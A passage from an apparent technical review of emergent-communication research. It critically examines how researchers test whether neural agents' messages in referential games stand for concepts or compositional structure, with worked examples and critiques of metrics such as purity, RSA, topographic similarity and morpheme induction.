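The early evidence was encouraging. Lazaridou and colleagues used an existing list that sorts their 463 objects into 20 categories, such as weapons and mammals. They grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often when each was the target, and measured the groups' purity. Purity is the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. If symbol A covers three weapons and one mammal, and symbol B covers four mammals and two vehicles, the purity is (3 + 4)/10, or 70%. For comparison, they also reassigned the symbols to objects at random.

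The sender that used 58 symbols had a purity of 46%, 27 points above chance. The sender that used only two had a purity of 21%, reportedly 15 points above chance, but that margin can't be right. Two groups have at most two majority categories, so a purity of 21% means at least one category contains 10.5% or more of the objects. Random groups would then also have a purity of at least 10.5%, not the 6% that the reported margin implies.

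Lazaridou and colleagues also tried to discourage low-level codes by showing the agents different pictures of the same objects. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. With otherwise identical settings, purity rose from 41% to 45%. But the sender also used a few more symbols, which raises the purity expected by chance, and the margin over chance fell from 23 points to 21. The researchers concluded that the symbols seemed to capture general conceptual properties of the objects rather than low-level visual ones.

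Purity is weak evidence that messages stand for concepts, because members of a category tend to look alike. For instance, many weapons are long and thin, so a symbol for long, thin shapes would group many weapons together.

### Comparing the agents' representations

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both games and looked inside the agents. Each agent receives a picture as a vector of 4,096 numbers from an image-recognition network, and converts it into its own latent representation. A direct comparison of the sender's vectors with the receiver's would be meaningless, since the seventh number in one has no particular relation to the seventh number in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares patterns of similarity instead:

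1. Give both networks the same set of images and record the vector that each network computes for each image.
2. Within each network, compute the cosine similarity of every pair of images. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
3. Rank the pairs from most to least similar, separately for each network.
4. Compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). A score of 1 means that the networks rank all the pairs identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

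The same procedure can compare an agent with its input. Here is an invented example with two pictures of dogs and one of a car.

| Pair | Similarity in the input | In the sender | In the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 and dog 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Dog 1 and car | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Dog 2 and car | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The sender and receiver rank the three pairs in the same order, so their RSA score is 1. Their ranking is the reverse of the input's, so each agent's score with the input is −1. The agents agree about which pictures are alike, but a person would think they were badly wrong.

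Bouchacourt and Baroni expected something quite different from their agents, because the image-recognition network already places different kinds of object far apart and the agents could have played well by preserving the similarities it finds between images. They trained 100 pairs of agents on each game, starting from different random weights, and counted a run as successful if the average reward reached 80%.

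| Game and outcome | Runs | Sender with receiver | Sender with input | Receiver with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures, success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same pictures, failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different pictures, success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different pictures, failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In successful runs, the two agents' latent representations became nearly the same but were only modestly related to the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest that agents have to drift away from the input to communicate. The first two rows fit this idea, though there were only four failures. The last two rows do not, because the failed pairs were slightly further from the input than the successful ones. The agents in failed pairs also scored 0.74 with each other, which shows that two agents can represent pictures quite similarly and still fail to communicate.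 The opposite may also happen, as *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) questions the hypothesis that agents who coordinate successfully must interpret their signals alike.

Bouchacourt and Baroni found that pictures of the same concept were less alike inside the sender than in the input. They measured similarity in standard deviations above the average for all pairs. Pictures of the same concept scored 1.94 in the input but only 0.57 in the sender. For pictures of the same broader class, such as mammals or furniture, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.30. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for the drift from the input, which is that the agents had learned to ignore irrelevant detail. They never have to tell one dog from another, so they might have stopped representing the differences between dogs. That would lower the correlation with the input even as their concepts became sharper,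 but it would also make pictures of the same concept more alike inside the sender.

Two pictures of avocados had a cosine similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender's representations. For a picture of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

The different-picture game did somewhat better. Similarity within a concept fell only to 1.07, and similarity within a broader class rose from 0.61 to 0.75. This game therefore seems to have encouraged the agents to attend somewhat to broad categories, although fewer than a fifth of the runs succeeded.

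### Messages about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni ran their noise test on agents from both games, replacing the pictures with vectors of random numbers. The table shows how often the best pair from each game succeeded, where guessing would succeed half the time.

| Trained on | Tested on same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
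| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Success on noise shows that agents can play without concepts. This was true even of the pair trained on the game meant to encourage concepts, which did slightly better on noise than on the task it had learned.

The symbols may still have been related to concepts when the pictures were real, even if the agents also succeed on noise. Suppose both agents compute how animal-like each picture is, and symbol A means that the target has the higher score. A vector of random numbers also gets a score, and two such vectors will almost never get the same one. The rule would therefore work on noise too, even though it sorts real pictures by a recognisable concept. The avocados and the drop in similarity within concepts are better evidence than the noise test that the symbols don't stand for concepts.

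Bouchacourt and Baroni also kept the same two noise vectors and changed which one was the target. The sender's most likely symbol changed for more than 99% of pairs. They took this as a sign that the sender compares the two inputs rather than describing the target alone. But a sender that described only the target would also change its symbol when the target changed, and no receiver could succeed with both targets if the symbol stayed the same. A more informative test would keep the target and replace the other input. The symbol should then stay the same if it describes the target, but would often change if it reflects a comparison.

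### Semantic consistency

These agents might have drifted because of some accident of their design or training. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, show that the game itself allows it. They start from the fact that a protocol with fewer messages than inputs must use some messages for several inputs. They call a protocol semantically consistent if inputs that receive the same message are, on average, more alike than inputs drawn at random. Formally,

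E[ Var(X | S(X) = m) ] < Var(X)

where X is the input, written as a vector, and S(X) is the message that the sender gives it. The right-hand side is the variance of all inputs, their average squared distance from the overall mean. The left-hand side is the variance within the group of inputs that share a message, averaged over messages according to how often each one occurs.

For example, a sender might have two messages for four equally likely inputs, the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10. The inputs have a mean of 5.5 and a total variance of 16.25. If each message covers two numbers, there are three possible groupings.

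| Grouping | Variance within messages | Share of variance explained | Success with one distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {9, 10} | 0.25 | 98% | 75% |
| {1, 9} and {2, 10} | 16 | 1.5% | 75% |
| {1, 10} and {2, 9} | 16.25 | 0% | 75% |

In a reconstruction game, the receiver's best reply to a message is the mean of the inputs that share it. Under the first grouping, the receiver answers 1.5 or 9.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. Under the third, both means are 5.5, so the receiver always gives the same answer and its error is 16.25, the same as if it had received no message. The best sender therefore chooses the first grouping.

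In a discrimination game with one distractor, drawn independently of the target, all three groupings work equally well. Half the time the distractor has the other message, so the receiver can rule it out. The rest of the time it has the same message as the target, and the receiver has to guess. The average loss is 0.35 nats for each grouping, so the agents do no better by grouping 1 with 2 than by grouping 1 with 10.

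The general proofs follow the same lines. For reconstruction, the loss with the best receiver equals the average variance within messages, which is also the objective of *k*-means clustering, a standard way of sorting data into compact groups. Minimising the loss therefore maximises the variance that the messages explain, so if at least one available protocol is semantically consistent, every optimal protocol must be.

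For discrimination, the best receiver discards every candidate that would have produced a different message and divides its probability equally among the rest. With one distractor, the loss is then proportional to

Σ P(m)²

where P(m) is how often the sender uses message m. Only the frequencies appear in this formula, and the loss is lowest when they are all equal. With more distractors the formula is longer but still contains nothing else. A sender that uses all its messages equally often is therefore optimal, no matter which inputs share a message.

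The definition is easy to satisfy. The variance within messages can never exceed the total variance, and equals it only if every message's group has exactly the same mean. The grouping {1, 9} and {2, 10} satisfies the definition, although it explains almost none of the variance. With real data, even messages assigned at random will usually satisfy it by a small margin, so experimenters have to measure how much variance the messages explain and compare it with a random baseline.

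The definition also treats Euclidean distance between inputs as a measure of how different they are in meaning. In the example, the grouping {1, 10} and {2, 9} explains no variance, yet a person could describe it as the outer numbers and the inner numbers. Pictures raise the same problem, because moving a red circle across the frame may change more pixels than replacing it with a red square. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring distances between the vectors a pretrained network produces from the images, instead of between pixels.

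The theorem also assumes that the receiver can respond to messages and candidates in any way, as if from a lookup table. Real networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so a grouping that keeps similar inputs together may be easier for them to learn. The theorem shows that an optimal discrimination protocol can be semantically inconsistent, but not how often training produces one.

### Shapes and handwritten digits

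Ben Zion and colleagues tested their predictions on two sets of images: Shapes, in which each image shows a single coloured shape at a random position, and MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits. The sender's messages had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. The researchers measured distances between vectors from a pretrained image encoder that they also built into the agents. For the baseline, they kept the number of images per message the same but shuffled which images went with which message. They tested both kinds of agent on picking the target from 41 candidates, and counted the candidate closest to the reconstructed image as the reconstruction agents' choice.

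| Images and game | Distinct messages | Targets found | Variance within messages | Shuffled baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 307 | 32% | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes, discrimination | 252 | 62% | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| Digits, reconstruction | 2,524 | 88% | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| Digits, discrimination | 402 | 79% | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |
| Digits, discrimination, distractors always other digits | 287 | 87% | 1,382 | 1,822 | 24% |

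As predicted, reconstruction gave the more consistent protocols on both sets. On Shapes, the reconstruction agents found the target only about half as often as the discrimination agents, so a higher success rate did not indicate a more consistent protocol. But the discrimination protocols were far from arbitrary, since they reduced the variance by 18% and 31% even though the game did not require any reduction.

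The theory also predicts that discrimination agents will spread their messages as widely as possible. Four symbols from a vocabulary of ten allow 10,000 messages, yet on the digits these agents used only 402, compared with 2,524 for the reconstruction agents. Ben Zion and colleagues do not explain this gap. It complicates the comparison, because a sender that uses more messages can form smaller and tighter groups. The shuffled baseline corrects for the part of this effect that occurs by chance, but not for the sender's greater opportunity to put close neighbours together. The two kinds of agent used more similar numbers of messages on Shapes, so the comparison there is fairer.

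The researchers then grouped the images by message and measured how often an image showed the most common digit in its group. The reconstruction agents did almost perfectly, even though they had never received labels. Ordinary discrimination agents did much worse.

A stricter property, which Ben Zion and colleagues call spatial meaningfulness, requires that inputs with *similar* messages also be more alike than random inputs. They prove that reconstruction leads to it if the receiver is simple enough and performs well enough, but their experiments were inconclusive. Grouping inputs by message cluster reduced their variance more with reconstruction than with discrimination on Shapes (4.4% versus 2.9%), but less on the digits (6.8% versus 9.2%).

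### Choosing the distractors

Choosing distractors that never share the target's label can push a discrimination game towards concepts. Ben Zion and colleagues analysed this version, in which a 7 never appears alongside another 7. With one distractor and equally common labels, the sender does best if it uses its messages evenly and uses each message only for images with the same label. In their experiment with digits, this version produced the largest gain over chance in how well messages matched digits. But ten messages are enough for perfect play, so a sender with more than ten can give two images of a 7 different messages for no meaningful reason.

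Harder distractors may not force the agents to develop richer concepts. If the distractors always have the *same* label as the target, a message meaning "7" is useless, and the sender does best to give different messages to images of the same digit. The messages then carry little information about which digit the image shows. They could depend on slant or thickness, which people would also recognise, or just as well on a few pixels.

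In a third version, the target is missing, and the receiver has to choose another image with the same label. An optimal sender then conveys as much information about the label as it can. The different-picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues uses the same idea. Training can fall far short of the optimum. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's experiments with that game, most runs failed, and the best pair could still communicate about noise. Both games use human labels to determine which pictures count as the same, so any concepts that emerge come partly from the designers.

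### Giving each agent its own view

In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) found a way to do this without labels. They gave the two agents the same photograph but randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred each agent's copy, so a code based on exact pixels would fail. The agents learned to see from scratch on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The sender could send one symbol from a vocabulary of 2,048, and the receiver had to pick the target from 128 candidates, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time.

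For each protocol, Dessì and colleagues measured the mutual information between symbols and photograph categories, then divided it by the average of their entropies to get a score from 0 to 1. They also ran the noise test, this time with images made of random pixels.

| Training | Success on new photographs | Success on noise | Normalised information about category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same view, separate vision networks | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
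| Same view, shared vision network | 92.8% | 84.7% | No better than chance |
| Different views, separate vision networks | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Different views, shared vision network | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

When the agents saw different views, their success on photographs fell by about ten points, but they could no longer communicate about noise. Their symbols matched categories about as well as clusters of a standard vision system's image features, which scored 0.59. Some symbols covered groups that are easy to recognise but have no single English word, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark.

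Dessì and colleagues warn that failure on noise is not enough to show that symbols have human-meaningful referents. A sender might fail because it gives every noise image the same symbol. Conversely, the agents in the first row of the table found the target in noise 43% of the time, yet their symbols still carried a good deal of information about categories. The noise test and the category measure therefore measure different things, and a tester needs both.

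Agreement between the agents did not distinguish these protocols. The correlation between the sender's and receiver's pairwise similarities was at least 0.96 in every setup, including the one whose symbols had no detectable relation to categories. A linear classifier was much more informative. It identified a photograph's category from the sender's visual features about 60% of the time after the agents trained with different views, but less than 5% of the time after they trained with the same view.

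In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare (2021) contrast communicating concepts with hashing. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and similar files need not have similar codes. Agents that hash images can identify the exact target without grouping it with similar images. To detect hashing, Mihai and Hare had the receiver rank 128 small photographs by how well they matched the message, then computed the average rank of those in the target's class. Pure hashing would give an average of about 60, while ranking the whole class first would give about 7.

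| Training | Target ranked first | Average rank of the target's class |
|---|---|---|
| Vision pretrained on labelled photographs | 90% | 46.3 |
| Vision learned in the game | 94% | 57.1 |
| Vision learned, each agent with its own view | 72% | 42.4 |
| Vision learned, only the sender's picture turned and made noisy | 90% | 55.8 |
| The same, with the sender also predicting how far its picture was turned | 72% | 42.9 |

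Agents that learned to see by playing the ordinary game were close to pure hashing. Separate views and the extra task each helped, but neither moved the agents more than about a third of the way from hashing to ranking by class, and both made them less successful. The extra task presumably helped because it is hard to tell which way up a picture is without recognising what it shows. Altering only the sender's picture made little difference. Mihai and Hare point out that the sender may learn to undo such a change.

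As in the first row, the older experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues used vision networks trained on labelled photographs, so some of the purity they measured may reflect that training.

Agents can also differ in how they process images. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) connected vision networks with different designs and training histories by training only small added layers. The messages were vectors of 16 or 64 numbers. With 16 numbers, mixed pairs picked the target out of 64 candidates 95.3% of the time, and all pairs performed at chance when tested on noise. The researchers looked for concepts in the messages with sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into a few active features that are easier to interpret. They report some evidence of high-level concepts, but do not rule out that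 the messages also carry low-level features. Most of these networks, too, had learned from labelled photographs.

### Changing what the agents find similar

If agents inherit concepts from their vision networks, changing the networks should change the messages. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues tested this in *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2021), using 64 objects that combined four colours, four sizes and four shapes. Normally, the training label for a tiny red cylinder puts all its weight on that object's own class. To bias a network towards colour, the researchers spread 60% of that weight evenly over the classes of the other 15 red objects, so that the network came to represent red objects as similar. They biased other networks towards size, shape or all three attributes.

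The bias carried over into the messages. On average, the messages removed 87% of the uncertainty about an attribute the agents' vision favoured and 47% of the uncertainty about the others. When the two agents had different biases, the sender's bias had more influence. This is good evidence of what the symbols stood for, because the content of the messages changed when the researchers changed the agents' vision.

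They also used RSA to compare an agent with a template in which two objects are more similar the more attributes they share. This tests for concepts more directly than a comparison with the output of an image network. An agent's score with this template rose from 0.44 before the game to more than 0.5 on average, as its vision network adapted. Communication therefore does not always make agents drift away from concepts. However, these agents usually saw different pictures of the target, and they continued to practise classifying the objects throughout. Either could have prevented the drift that Bouchacourt and Baroni found.

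### Holding representations to the input

In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues returned to the drift, which they thought the field had neglected. They used a standard game with photographs, chose distractors from the target's category, and gave the agents features from a newer vision network, DinoV2. The agents' representations again moved towards each other and away from the input, and the agents could communicate about noise. The drift also appeared with two other vision networks and with all 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length they tried, though a larger vocabulary reduced it.

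The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss:

(1 − RSA between sender and receiver) + (1 − RSA between sender and input) + (1 − RSA between receiver and input)

The first term alone would not have helped, since agents can agree with each other perfectly while drifting away from the input. With all three terms, the drift stopped, and the agents succeeded as often as before.

If drift had been the main obstacle to concepts, the penalty should have helped the agents on tasks that need them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this with Winoground, a set of paired pictures whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". The agents did no better with the penalty, and they could still communicate about noise better than chance. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because the penalty also made the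 agents represent noise more similarly, raising their RSA score on it from 0.43 to 0.54.

A simpler explanation may be that the penalty constrains how the agents represent pictures but not what the sender puts in the message. A sender can represent every object in a photograph faithfully and still send a symbol for the photograph's average brightness. RSA on the agents' latent representations cannot detect this because it does not include the messages. Alignment between the agents did correlate strongly (0.84) with topographic similarity, a common measure of structure in messages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report alignment as well, in case a change in topographic similarity is only a side effect of the agents becoming more alike.

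*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) gives two agents different vision networks and separately altered views of each image, lets them exchange only strings of symbols, and applies RSA to both the strings and the visual representations. *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) tries to recover the picture from the message. It fine-tunes a text-to-image model on pairs of images and messages from a trained sender, then scores how well the generated images match the originals.

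A generated picture of a dog would be easier to interpret than a correlation, but this method has the usual weakness of a probe. The image generator is powerful enough that it could learn to decode a hash, at least for images like those it was fine-tuned on. It has also already learned what photographs usually look like, so it may produce a plausible picture from a message that contains very little information. A tester can check for the second problem by giving the generator mismatched messages. If the pictures match the originals just as well, their detail came from the generator.

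## Testing whether parts of a message have their own meaning

The tests for concepts treat each message as a single unit, but many senders produce strings of symbols, and the parts of a string may have meanings of their own. In a compositional code, the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. For example, anyone who understands "blue" and "square" can understand "blue square" without having heard the phrase before. A holistic code instead has a separate label for each input. To describe every combination of 100 colours and 100 shapes, a compositional code needs 200 words and a holistic one needs 10,000 labels. A receiver that has learned 9,000 of those labels still cannot work out what the others mean.

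Holistic messages, whose parts have no meaning of their own, can still have content. If each of 16 equally likely objects has its own arbitrary label, the label carries 4 bits, the maximum, and a receiver that has learned the code can identify every object without error. Structure matters for whether the agents can communicate about something new. The simplest test, as Lazaridou and Baroni describe it, is to train agents on blue objects and on squares, but not on blue squares, then see whether they can communicate about a blue square. Success shows that the agents generalise, but it doesn't show how they do it.

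### Topographic similarity

The standard measure of structure is topographic similarity, the degree to which similar inputs have similar messages. It works like representational similarity analysis, with messages in place of one network's activations:

1. For every pair of inputs, count the attributes that differ.
2. For the same pair, find the edit distance between the messages, which is the smallest number of symbols to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.
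3. Compute Spearman's correlation between the two lists of distances.

Two codes can describe the same four objects. In the compositional code, a red circle is AX, a red square is AY, a blue circle is BX and a blue square is BY. The shuffled code swaps the messages for the two squares, so a red square is BY and a blue square is AY.

| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edit distance, compositional | Edit distance, shuffled |
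|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Topographic similarity | | 1 | −0.5 |

Both codes identify every object perfectly. Of the 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects, 8 score 1 and 16 score −0.5. A sender that assigned the messages at random would therefore have a perfectly compositional code a third of the time, so a high score means little in a language this small.

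### Tracking one attribute at a time

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, proposed a more specific measure, positional disentanglement. It is high if each position in the message tracks a single attribute. For the symbol s in a given position, let a₁ be the attribute it carries most information about and a₂ the runner-up. The position's score is

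[ I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂) ] / H(s)

where H(s) is the entropy of the symbol, and the language's score is the average over positions. In the compositional code, the first symbol carries 1 bit about colour and none about shape, and its entropy is 1 bit, so it scores 1. The second symbol also scores 1. In the shuffled code, the second symbol still tracks shape perfectly. But the sender uses A for the red circle and the blue square, so the first symbol carries no information about either attribute by itself and scores 0. The average is 0.5. The receiver still needs the first symbol, because it gives the colour once the shape is known.

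A companion measure, bag-of-symbols disentanglement, counts how often each symbol occurs and ignores its position. It suits codes in which order does not matter, as in "cats and dogs". Chaabouni and colleagues built a small language in which each symbol had one meaning wherever it occurred. It scored 1 on this measure, 0.43 on the positional one and 0.75 on topographic similarity. Another of their languages had the same topographic similarity but scored only 0.13 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement. A low score on one measure may therefore mean only that the code has a different kind of structure.

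### Restrictions that led to compositional codes

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) followed up early reports of human-like codes by looking for the conditions that produced them. One agent, the answerer, saw an object with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. The other, the questioner, had to name two of the object's attributes, and only it knew which two. Each agent sent one symbol in each of two rounds. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the 64 objects and tested them on the rest.

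| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers round 1 | Success in training | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

Guessing both attributes would succeed about 6% of the time. With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. With twelve symbols, enough for one per attribute value, the answerer still used its two replies together to identify a pair of values, so the second reply had no meaning on its own. It answered each question separately only when it had four symbols and no memory.

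Even then, the meaning of the answerer's symbols depended on the question. The reply 1 meant "triangle" after a question about shape and "blue" after one about colour. A tester who compared the replies with the object's attributes but ignored the questions could easily have missed the code.

Later methods also build in restrictions. In *CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026), the agents first play a game in which all the targets share one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square for "blue". They store what they learn in a codebook, a fixed set of vectors that serve as words, and then use these words to describe new images. The method reached perfect accuracy and compositionality on several datasets, in some cases without further training for the second step. But the designers supplied much of the structure by choosing the shared concepts and matching the message length to the number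 of concepts in each description.

### New combinations without compositional codes

Chaabouni and colleagues questioned whether agents need such restrictions to generalise. Their agents played a reconstruction game with objects that had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. The researchers withheld 10% of the combinations from training and studied only the pairs of agents that learned the rest almost perfectly. Success on the withheld combinations rose steeply with the number of possible inputs, but the variety of combinations also mattered. Agents succeeded on 92.7% of the withheld combinations when 10,000 objects covered every combination of 100 values for each of two attributes, but on 22.8% when the same number of objects covered only a quarter of the combinations of 200 values for each. Poor generalisation in a world of 64 objects, such as the one Kottur and colleagues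 used, may therefore result more from the size of the world than from the agents.

The agents' success on new combinations was almost unrelated to how compositional their codes were. Chaabouni and colleagues looked for a correlation in 141 settings and found a significant one for at least one of the three measures in only four. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they usually ran each setting only ten times, so a correlation had to reach about 0.8 to pass their threshold. More convincing evidence comes from a single setting, where codes with over 98% success on new combinations had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity scores from 0.11 to 0.64.

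High positional disentanglement predicted success on new combinations more reliably than success predicted high disentanglement. Of the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% had a success rate above 80% on new combinations. Only 11% of the codes with topographic similarity above 0.5 did as well.

To see how an imperfectly compositional code could generalise, the researchers took one that scored 0.70 for positional disentanglement and replaced some of the symbols in its messages with symbols from other messages. Each message had three symbols for two attributes.

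| Symbols left in place | Attribute 1 correct | Attribute 2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1% | 3% |
| Second only | 1% | 68% |
| Third only | 89% | 1% |
| First and second | 1% | 100% |
| First and third | 100% | 3% |
| Second and third | 89% | 69% |

The third symbol conveyed most of attribute 1 and the second most of attribute 2. The first was useless alone but resolved cases that the other two left ambiguous. Because this test intervenes on the message, it shows how the receiver uses each part, which none of the three scores can show. A second code generalised equally well with a positional score of only 0.05. Replacing any one of its symbols cut accuracy on each attribute to 31% or less, so the receiver depended on all three together.

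Compositional codes did have another advantage. When Chaabouni and colleagues froze the sender and trained a new receiver, it learned the more compositional codes faster. Learning speed had a correlation of 0.87 with positional disentanglement for a receiver like the original, but only 0.35 for one with a different design. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, found that this advantage depends on the task. Some of their hand-built non-compositional languages were at least as easy to learn as compositional ones and generalised at least as well.

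People seem to rely on structure more than neural networks do. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, suggest that this is because people cannot remember a separate label for every meaning, while networks often can. This may explain why training puts little pressure on networks to find a regular code, but not how networks handle combinations they have never seen, for which they have no stored label.

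### Synonyms and free word order

Conklin (2025) argues in *Information Structure in Mappings*, a thesis that includes work first published in 2023, that the codes were already compositional and that the usual measures treat variation as a lack of structure. People understand new sentences despite the variation in human languages, which have synonyms, such as "loves" and "adores", and words with several meanings, such as "bank". Basque allows several word orders, and the English word "went" combines an action and a tense in one form.

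Changing just one message in the four-object language can lower its topographic similarity considerably. If the message for a red square changes from AY to CY, where C is a synonym for A, topographic similarity falls from 1 to 0.71. If the message changes to YA, with the same symbols in the opposite order, topographic similarity falls to 0.5.

Conklin measured four kinds of variation: synonymy, multiple meanings, free word order, and the encoding of several roles in the same positions. The agents had to communicate 15,625 combinations of subject, verb and object in strings of up to six letters. The test combinations differed more from the training examples than a random sample would. The table compares the agents' codes with a regular code and a random one. Average variation runs from 0 to 1.

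| Code | Success on test combinations | Average variation | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, built by hand | – | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Small networks | 73% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Medium networks | 82% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Large networks | 81% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random | – | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even the regular code scored only 0.62 for topographic similarity, so a tester should compare an emergent code's score with that of a regular code in the same game, not with 1. Variation predicted poor generalisation early in training, but the relation faded once the codes were regular enough for the task.

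Conklin disagrees with Chaabouni and colleagues partly over the meaning of "compositional". Conklin treats success on new combinations as evidence that a code is compositional, while Chaabouni and colleagues treat it as a separate property that a compositional code might or might not explain. Conklin also has evidence that does not depend on the definition. In the most variable code from the small networks, verbs usually came near the start of the message, subjects in the middle and objects at the end, so the code had recognisable structure despite a topographic similarity of only 0.28. Other low-scoring codes may not have this kind of structure, and the code with a positional score of 0.05 could still work in some other way.

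### Extracting rules

A score cannot tell a researcher which part of a message means "blue". Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, extract rules that link symbols to attributes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an attribute, such as colour, and group the messages by its value.
2. Within each group, find the positions where every message has the same symbol.
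3. Where several positions vary together, treat them as one combination.
4. Discard positions that hold the same symbol in every group, since they distinguish nothing.

In the compositional four-object code, the procedure groups AX and AY under "red" and finds A in the first position of both. If the red square's message were CY instead of AY, the two messages would have no symbol in common, and the procedure would find no rule for "red". The method can therefore fail when messages vary in the way Conklin describes.

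Vanderplaetse and colleagues first tried the procedure on drawings of two shapes in one of four spatial relations. In one condition, seven of the ten positions in every message never changed. The other three distinguished some of the shapes, but the researchers found no rule for the spatial relation, which fits the receivers' success rate of only 24%. When the two shapes were different but both filled in, the sender used the same symbol in all three positions. The procedure could detect this only because the researchers had listed "both shapes filled" as an attribute to test, in addition to the individual shapes.

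The second dataset contained photographs of people, animals and round objects, with 18 attributes taken from existing labels. Receivers succeeded about 95% of the time, and the procedure found 12 to 25 rules per sender, even though topographic similarity was close to zero. For one sender, each rule covered all the positions that varied and stood for a single value, such as "skateboarding". Vanderplaetse and colleagues interpret this code as largely holistic. A large number of rules is therefore not evidence that the parts of a message have separate meanings.

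Some rules may also arise by chance. Suppose a message has eight positions, each filled at random with one of two symbols, and an attribute value occurs with only four messages. A given position has a 1 in 8 chance of holding the same symbol in all four messages, so the chance that at least one of the eight positions does is 66%. Discarding rare messages, as the researchers did for the drawings, makes such coincidences more likely because it leaves fewer messages in each group. The researchers reported the numbers of rules without a baseline from shuffled messages.

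### Extracting morphemes

A part with its own meaning may be longer than one symbol and may appear anywhere in the message. Linguists call the smallest meaningful parts of words morphemes, such as "un-" and "-ed". Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, find them with an algorithm called CSAR, for "count, select, ablate, repeat":

1. List every string of consecutive symbols in the messages and every set of attribute values in the inputs.
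2. For each string and each set, count how often they occur together and compute the mutual information between the presence of one and the presence of the other.
3. Record the pair with the highest value, and delete it wherever the two occur together.
4. Recalculate and repeat, never letting a pair's value rise above what it was before.

Unlike ASRD, this method tolerates synonyms, since a string need not appear every time its meaning does. Boldt and Mortensen tested it on artificial languages with known morphemes, some of which included synonyms, random word order or meaningless symbols. It scored 0.79, where 1 would mean finding every morpheme exactly and nothing else, compared with 0.38 for the better of two methods borrowed from machine translation. On English words, it matched a final "ed" with the past tense, but it also matched a final "s" with "boy". Boldt and Mortensen think an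 earlier step had probably deleted part of the correct form.

In all five emergent languages they analysed, synonymy was greater than ambiguity, which supports Conklin's description. Forms averaged between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols, so measures applied to one symbol at a time could miss many of them. Most forms stood for one or two attribute values. However, one entry in the list for four-attribute objects pairs a complete ten-symbol message with all four values, so it labels a single object.

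The results for one game with pictures are harder to believe. The pictures showed five shapes and six colours, yet CSAR found 1,124 morphemes. The first six on the list match the same symbol, 29, with "ellipse", "gray", "green", "rectangle", "triangle" and "white". The language may have many synonyms, but an algorithm that always picks the best of thousands of pairs will also find some that match by chance. Nobody knows the true morphemes of an emergent language, so researchers cannot directly check how accurate CSAR is on one.

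CSAR also needs each input already divided into attribute values, which it treats as an unordered set. It therefore cannot distinguish "a red circle above a blue square" from "a blue square above a red circle" unless the researcher supplies a separate value for each arrangement.

### Roots, endings and random languages

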